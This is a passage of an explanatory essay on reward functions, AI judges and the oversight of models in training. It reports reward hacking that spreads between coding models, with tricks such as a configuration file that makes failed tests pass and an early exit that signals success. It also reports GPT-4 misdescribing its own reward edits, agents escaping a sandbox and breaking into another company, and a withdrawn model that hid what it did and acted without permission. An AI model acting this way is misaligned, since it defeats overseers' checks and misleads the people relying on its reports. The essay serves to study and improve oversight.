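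*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a larger learner reached this point no sooner than a smaller one. Learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against a proxy with only 12 million, and their gold scores peaked after almost the same amount of drift from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both learners. The larger learner gained less from training, partly because it started out better. Results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters, which is larger than one learner and smaller than the other, so in this experiment it made little difference whether the learner or the proxy was bigger. According to the paper, this contradicts some of the team's other findings and may be a quirk of the set-up.

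A newer study suggests that the amount of feedback can matter more than the size of the model that gives it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold model with 70 billion parameters compares pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learn from its choices. The learner's performance then grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

Further optimisation brings no benefit once the learner's permitted drift from the original model, measured as a KL divergence (K), exceeds the natural log of the number of comparisons (M). Collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 would improve performance by about 12%, since √(ln 100,000 / ln 10,000) is about 1.12. The large model may contain a lot of information about good answers, but the learner benefits only from what the comparisons convey.

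Wang, Tian and colleagues nevertheless argue that reward hacking gets worse as learners become more capable. In their account, learners first exploit surface features such as length, then invent reasoning, and finally tamper with tests and tools. The 2022 result doesn't rule this out, because those learners only wrote text for a reward model to score and had no test files to edit.

Using a capable language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) uses school maths problems to examine whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the learner matters more. It warns that language models are easy to exploit when they judge answers without worked examples. More capable judges held up better in Wong and colleagues' experiments, but a test before training had not revealed the difference.

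### What a teacher passes on besides the lesson

A supervisor may also teach things that nobody intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then tended to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

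The usual explanation is that if teacher and student began as the same model, the changes that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other preferences, such as a liking for cats. In a model with different weights, the same numbers need not have any connection with cats.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect to be strong but fragile. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

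new weights = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r sets how narrow they are, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the test left out the introductory instructions used in training, which cut the 50% result to 13%.

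Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is common enough that its side effects can still matter in practice. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### A preference hidden in the scores

The teacher in these experiments wrote the training text. A judge only scores what the learner writes, which seems to convey much less information. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge could still pass on a preference, using two copies of the same Qwen model. A neutral learner wrote five number lists for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much more likely a judge that loved cats was to write each list than a neutral judge, then labelled the highest-scoring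 list as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Training on these labels made the learner favour cats a little more, and training on the reversed labels made it favour them less.

This method isolates the bias by subtracting the neutral judge's score, whereas ordinary training uses the whole score. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore used the whole score as the reward. The students, models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student that had been made to favor a particular animal, and the reward was the probability the judge assigned to each list. The researchers also trained an identical student under a judge that favored a different animal, to separate the effect of the animal from everything else that training changes.

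In the first step of training, a student's preference B for the animal changes by approximately

ΔB ≈ η · Σ A(c) · k(c)

Here η is the learning rate, and A(c) is how far the judge scored list c above or below the student's other attempts. The last factor, k(c), is how much more probable the list becomes when the student's preference for the animal rises. The student picks up the judge's preference if the judge happens to score lists with a high k higher than others. With invented words, for example, judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with the name of their animal.

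Kim and Choi found a transfer in 17 of the 46 combinations of student, judge, text type and animals that they could test. The transfer was tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The answers students actually gave shifted in only two combinations, which could be chance. In a further test, a judge that loved being harsh moved one student's description of itself towards harshness, even though the judge had scored only meaningless strings.

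When the judge came from another model family or was a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers detected no transfer in any combination. These judges had the same preferences, but they showed up in different lists. The more capable judge was safer here, apparently because it was a different model and not because it was more capable.

Both studies used the probability that the judge assigns to a text, which is a precise number. A score from 1 to 5, given by a grader that reads a rubric, contains less information about the grader, so these results may overstate the risk with ordinary graders.

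### Why a robot controller is a different kind of learner

Subliminal learning is unlikely to affect the Shadow Hand's policy. The policy starts with random weights, so it shares no starting point with GPT-4. It outputs joint positions and has nothing that corresponds to a favourite animal or a harsh tone. It is also trained only on the reward, never on GPT-4's text.

GPT-4 can still pass on its assumptions, such as that a robot should run upright, through what its code rewards. An engineer can find such an assumption by reading the code, but when a model passes on a preference for wolves through lists of numbers, nobody can detect it by reading them.

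Some learners, such as SIMA 2's game player, fall between these cases. The player is a Gemini model, and another Gemini model scores its attempts. Unlike a small robot controller, it shares a background with its teacher, but it learns from scores instead of the teacher's text. The experiments with animals are a reason to check such a learner for unintended changes, but they don't show that it has any.

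### Cheating that spreads from weak models to strong ones

A supervisor that reads its learner's work can also pick up the learner's habits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first produced two small models that cheat. They trained the models on documents about how a test program works, then with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. One learned to add a configuration file that makes failed tests count as passed, and the other learned to end the test program early with a signal that means success.

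Other models, which were not retrained, then received a few of these submissions, all written for different problems, as references for their own work. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed stricter tests that the trick couldn't affect.

| Model that read the code | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
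|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The cheating model behind the first two columns has 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the frontier models. Their greater ability didn't stop them from copying the trick and may have helped them do it. The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of the test setup. A capable model can resist cheating, as GPT-5.5 did in some situations, but when it could revise failed work after seeing the test results, it cheated 15% to 25% of the time.

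Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating would spread through a chain of models that each learn from the previous one's passing submissions. While cheating is rare, each step multiplies its share by

R = k · θ / u

Here k is the number of examples a model sees, θ is the probability that it cheats when one of them is a cheat, and u is its success rate when none are. With k = 5, θ = 5% and u = 50%, R is 0.5 and cheating dies out. On harder problems, where u is 20%, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro models working on hard problems, cheating became more common at each step, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

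Agents that run training have similar channels. For example, ENPIRE's agents copy one another's code, so a shortcut that passes the fixed success check without completing the task could spread to all eight stations.

The models in the table were writing code. When models reviewed code instead, they did much better and blocked most of the cheating, although they also rejected some honest solutions. Most of them let more cheating through when they could see that the code had passed its tests, so a supervisor should inspect the work before seeing the score.

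### Supervisor and learner from one family

Developers often choose the supervisor and the learner from the same model family because those models are available and work well together. The two may then miss the same things. Language models tend to give high ratings to their own answers and to answers that resemble their training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when a judge and a learner adapt to each other, they can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

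An obvious fix is to use a different model as the judge, or several. Suppose padding an answer adds 2 points to one judge's score and nothing to another's. Averaging the two scores cuts the reward for padding to 1 point, and taking the lower score removes it. But if padding adds 2 points to both scores, neither method helps.

It therefore matters a great deal how much judges have in common. Kim and Choi found, encouragingly, that using a different judge stopped any detectable transfer of hidden preferences. But Wong and colleagues found that learners that had adapted to one judge also fooled judges that had played no part in training. Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet data, so using a new judge is better at removing one model's peculiarities than at removing mistakes that models share.

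A check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion is more independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for such checks with examples from systems that improve themselves. In one, a program that revised prompts came to begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of keywords that raised the judge's scores. The judge had agreed with people on 80% of the examples used to adjust it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

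External checks have gaps too. The three known tricks had no effect on Hu and colleagues' stricter tests, but the tests still passed some programs that had memorised the expected answers. Where no program can check the work, developers can at least make the judge less predictable. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random selection of the rubric's items at every training step. The paper also proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins.

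### As the learner catches up

A judge's bias has more influence as the learner improves. Early on, answers differ greatly in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge's bias has one of 0.5, bias accounts for 6% of the variance in the scores (0.25/4.25). Later, when all the answers are good and the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.3, the same bias accounts for 74% (0.25/0.34), so the learner is trained mostly on the judge's bias. The reverse happens when the grader only marks success or failure, since false passes matter less as failures become rare.

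The supervisor's explanations also lose value once the learner knows as much as the supervisor, because the supervisor would make the same mistakes. If the learner pulls ahead, the arrangement becomes weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable model supervises a more capable one. The weaker model can't teach skills it lacks, so its imperfect feedback is meant to bring out abilities the stronger model already has. The stronger model may instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

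Developers could replace the supervisor before that happens. In the scheme that Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each of their games. When the final model was 400 points more capable than the first overseer, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of debates, barely better than guessing, and in 13.5% of Mafia games, 10.0% of code reviews and 9.4% of wargames.

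These are projections from fitted lines. In the code games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won no more than about half the time against the weakest overseers. Still, the projections suggest that the supervisor should stay more capable than the learner, or that the learner's results should be easy to check without that advantage. A camera program that recognises a fastened zip tie doesn't get worse as the robot gets better. No equivalent program exists for checking medical advice or research plans, so the supervisor's advantage matters most when the learner writes those.

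## What people no longer decide or see, and how to inspect the reward

In the Eureka experiments on the Isaac Gym tasks, most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards for the same task, and a few correlated negatively. Two programs can look different and still do the same thing, so Ma and colleagues compared the programs' outputs. They collected every step of a training run under a Eureka reward, calculated the reward that the Eureka function and the expert's function would each give for that step, and measured the Pearson correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the rewards rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

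Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. One reward for the cube task had a correlation of −0.26 with the expert's reward, yet it scored 1.45 on the normalised scale, where 1 matches the expert. A reward for opening the cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 and scored 11.98, though the scale exaggerates results on that task.

### Useful discoveries or unpredictable code

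Ma and colleagues see these rewards as discoveries. They argue that on hard tasks an expert's reward is less likely to be close to the best one, which leaves room for counterintuitive ideas. A less flattering reading is that GPT-4 wrote functions whose effects no person would have predicted, and the search kept the ones that happened to work.

The correlation can't settle this, because even two sensible rewards for the same goal can be negatively correlated. Suppose a gripper slows down as it approaches a handle, so its distance falls from 10 centimetres to 6, 3, 1 and then 0. A reward for the distance covered in each step gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. A reward equal to minus the remaining distance gives −6, −3, −1 and 0. Both encourage the gripper to reach the handle, but their correlation is −0.98. The measurement also covers only the situations that one learner met during training.

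The cube reward's code is more informative. It multiplies a rotation term by a fingertip term, then subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is 10 centimetres or more from the cube's centre. Within that limit, the fingertip term rewards closeness, as it should. Beyond it, the code multiplies the distance by zero before applying the exponential, which gives exp(0) = 1, the highest possible value.

| Distance of the five fingertips | Reward for a perfectly aligned cube |
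|---|---|
| All at 5 cm | 0.61 |
| All at 9 cm | 0.41 |
| All beyond 10 cm | 0.50 |
| Four at 5 cm, one beyond 10 cm | 0.19 |

A hand with all its fingertips at 9 centimetres would therefore get more reward by moving them away from the cube. The rotation term is also odd, because it is 1 both for an aligned cube and for one half a turn off, but 0.78 for one 120 degrees off. It rises to 1.65 if the simulator stores the aligned orientation with all four signs reversed. The underlying error can range from −1 to 0.5, although a comment in the code gives its range as 0 to 1.

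An engineer who reviewed this function would probably have rejected it and lost a reward that worked better than the expert's. Ma and colleagues are right that the search found something useful, but the testing deserves the credit, because GPT-4's own comment misdescribes what its code computes.

### Four things that become harder to see

Five Eureka searches produce up to 400 candidate reward functions for a single task. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 33 hours. Someone who reads only the winner learns what the final policy was trained on, but doesn't see what the search discarded, such as a gentler version that scored slightly lower.

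Readable code can also have effects that the reader doesn't expect. In one version of a humanoid's reward, GPT-4 labelled a line as a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The line checks whether two of the 108 numbers that describe the robot's state are exactly zero. According to the observation code printed in the same paper, those two numbers are joint forces, not foot contacts, so the penalty should rarely apply. If it did, the line would count the cases across all the simulated robots and subtract the total from each robot's reward. Even a correct version would have been a strange choice, because both feet leave the ground in running. The robot stopped jumping after this revision anyway, so something else must have changed its behaviour.

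A grader model's explanation may have played no part in producing its score. Sadikoglu and colleagues report that the panel of video models in ROOT's experiments, which had instructions to assess limb coordination, gave 3.94 out of 5 to one method's trot that scored 0% on the measure computed from the simulator. A convincing explanation would not have made that rating more accurate. People can test an explanation by changing what it mentions. If a grader's explanation is that a robot lost points for dragging its hind legs, a similar video with the legs lifted should score higher.

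Finally, the supervisor may revise the reward partway through, which makes scores from different stages hard to compare. When GPT-4 rescaled the running humanoid's speed term, the term's value at the same speed fell from about 200 to about 3, so a chart spanning the change would show a steep drop even if the behaviour had not changed. If training continues from an earlier policy, the learner may also keep behaviours it learned under an old reward, and reading the latest version would not explain them.

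### Compared with what?

Defenders of generated reward code can reply that a learned reward model is harder to inspect. It has no formula to read, and Beigi and colleagues point out that the usual defences against reward hacking include no explicit way to check whether a high score from such a model reflects real quality or an exploited flaw. With code, anyone can change one input and calculate the result, as in the table above.

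Human judgement isn't transparent either. Ma and colleagues print a reward function that an expert wrote for a task in which two robot hands push two blocks to separate goals. The code contains several disabled lines, apparently left over from trial and error, and calculates a penalty for large movements but never uses it. A comment lists five parts of the total reward, including a penalty for falling, but the formula adds up only distances. An engineer who adjusts weights until the robot looks right may leave no record of why they chose those weights.

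GPT-4's reward for the same task is short and uses descriptive names, and Ma and colleagues offer it as an example of code that people can inspect and edit. It also appears to have a serious flaw. It uses the position of only one object and rewards that object for being close to both goals, while the task metric gives full credit only when each of the two blocks is at its own goal. The clear layout makes the flaw quick to find, which supports their point about inspection, but a person still has to read the code.

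### What "run fast" leaves to the model

An instruction to run as fast as possible specifies only speed. It leaves open how upright the robot should be, how hard it may strain its motors, how much wear is acceptable and what counts as running. The task metric for the humanoid leaves these questions open too, because it measures only the distance covered.

GPT-4 has to answer them when it picks the constants. In the log of the running humanoid, its revised reward was

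exp(speed/5) + exp(torso height/10) − exp(effort/5)

At 5 metres per second, lowering the torso by 10 centimetres reduces the reward by about 0.011 points, and running 0.02 metres per second faster offsets the loss. The reward therefore hardly discourages crouching. GPT-4 had changed the posture constant from 1 to 10, explaining that this would balance the two terms, but the change made posture matter almost 30 times less. No person chose this trade-off between posture and speed, and the person who asked for a fast runner may never learn of it.

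Some of this delegation is intended, because a user who had to set every constant would be doing the engineer's old job. However, when an engineer chooses a bad constant, colleagues can ask why and hold the engineer responsible. GPT-4 can give a reason when asked, but the reason may not match the code. Someone therefore has to approve the trade-offs as well as the instruction, and needs to see them in a form a person can judge, such as "10 centimetres of posture for 0.02 metres per second".

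### Twenty viewers and two runners

Ma and colleagues tested what a person's comments can add in a variant of Eureka where they replace the task metric. The first robot moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment, the next alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck. The third hopped on one foot.

In the fourth version, GPT-4 added terms against hopping and dropped the penalty for a low torso. Its explanation didn't mention the deletion and listed an increase in the reward for an upright torso, although that line had not changed. The person noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back. GPT-4 restored it, but not a reward for height that it had removed at the same time.

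The researchers then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the best runner from the ordinary Eureka search. The students had no part in the research, and their experience with reinforcement learning varied widely. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

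Most of these students did not prefer the higher-scoring runner. But all 20 compared the same two robots on one task, so the result is little evidence of how often comments would improve other policies. Students also can't judge motor strain from a video, and their preference doesn't measure safety, which the study could have tested directly by counting falls on uneven ground.

### Inspecting a reward, step by step

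An inspection should start before the model writes any code, with the person in charge listing the intended behaviour and the forbidden outcomes, using numbers where possible. People who write this list after watching the robot may adjust it to fit what they have seen. For the humanoid, the list might require running upright on alternating legs and forbid hopping on one foot or lowering the torso below one metre. To address wear, an engineer could also set limits on the jerkiness of the joints and the smoothness of foot contacts, both of which Sadikoglu and colleagues measured on a real robot dog over seven or eight trials for each controller.

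The next step is to keep every version of the reward, along with the prompt, the training settings, the resulting policy and its videos. ROOT saves much of this automatically, including failed attempts. A line-by-line comparison of two versions would have revealed the missing torso penalty without anyone having to remember it. The supervisor model should not be able to edit these records.

During training, the engineer should plot how much each component adds to the total, after applying its weight and sign, because a component's name can be misleading. In the expert's reward for pouring from a kettle, a component called the right-hand distance reward has positive values, but the function subtracts it, so a lower value is better. The engineer should also plot the task metric, because a component's curve can stay flat while performance improves. In one log from the cube task, the rotation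 term stayed around 0.3 while the number of successful turns in a row rose from under one to more than nine. The simulator sets a new target after each success, so even a skilled hand often holds a cube that is far from its target.

People can then run the reward function on recorded episodes whose quality they already know. These should include a good attempt, a near miss, an example of each forbidden outcome, a robot that does nothing and one that repeats a rewarded step. The comparison should use the total reward for each episode, since small repeated bonuses add up. If a bad episode outscores a good one, the reward should be fixed before training continues. The same test works for a grader model, where it also helps to change something irrelevant, such as the camera angle, and see whether the score changes.

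Once a policy has trained, people should watch the episodes with the highest reward. Training makes high-reward behaviour more common, so a trick that earns reward without doing the task properly is likely to appear in these episodes early. Suppose 5 of 1,000 episodes contain such a trick. A random sample of 60 would miss all five about 73% of the time, but a viewer who watched the top 20 by reward would see them if the trick earns more reward than doing the task properly. Episodes in which the reward and the task metric disagree most are also worth watching.

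After that, people judge a random sample of new episodes that played no part in choosing the reward. They should not see the reward or the grader's explanation first, since either could influence them. Their judgements can add information that a metric lacks. In Sadikoglu and colleagues' study, viewers favoured ROOT over the other methods as a group for two gaits of a simulated four-legged robot, although the best of those methods had scored higher than ROOT on a measure of foot contacts.

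The last part of the procedure is a set of conditions for stopping training, such as any forbidden outcome on a real robot or a fall in agreement between the grader and the human judges. People need to agree on these conditions before training starts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for language models. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is useful because training stops when nobody is sure, without the team having to prove harm first. ENPIRE's fixed limits on robot movement serve the same purpose without waiting for a person to act.

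### How many episodes to check

Suppose people watch n random episodes and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes 60 episodes without a failure, the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 5%, because a policy that failed 5% of the time would complete 60 episodes without a failure only 4.6% of the time.

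| Random episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

One failure among the 60 raises the upper bound to just under 8%. If the judges overlook a fifth of all failures, finding none in a sample of 60 only supports an upper bound of about 6%. The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A rate of 1% may be fine for a robot in a video game, but a factory robot that makes 10,000 attempts a day would fail 100 times a day.

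The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will face in use. Sixty attempts from the same starting position amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. A laboratory sample gives no bound for a different floor, a new object or a person who walks into the robot's path. The result applies only to the policy that people watched, so they need a new sample after further training. Random sampling is worst at finding rare but serious failures, so people have to search for them by setting up difficult situations.

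### What developers tell people about training

The companies that build the largest language models also need to inspect rewards, and they have had recent reasons to explain how. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

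*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during training, which makes sense when a model can do damage before its release. The company describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each generation of models brings new abilities.

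Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble the steps above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends manual checks of training data, graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test, records that nobody can alter, and alerts that reach a person on call and pause the run automatically. It also recommends hiding the learner's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. That reasoning can reveal an intention to cheat, but if a grader rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the learner may stop writing such intentions down, and the people and programs that monitor it lose a valuable clue. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

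OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases had become part of the company's own process by November. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording leaves open which decisions reach either body.

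Other models do most of the daily monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes read the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents decide whether to alert a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A replay is a fairly easy test because the developers already knew what had happened. An incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many incidents the system misses.

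Outsiders learn about a model's behaviour mainly from its system card, a document about tests and known problems that developers usually publish at release. A model that a company holds back may never get one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the reasons in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI deserves credit for discussing the failure openly, but the quoted remarks contain no failure rates or sample sizes. In the same post, thezvi writes that OpenAI's safety-case guidelines might not be enough, but would be far better than current practice if fully carried out.

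The law now requires some disclosure. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, although they have called for independent assessments. An independent assessor could do most of the inspection described above, but would need the old versions of the reward, access to the graders, and a random sample of episodes that the company had not chosen.
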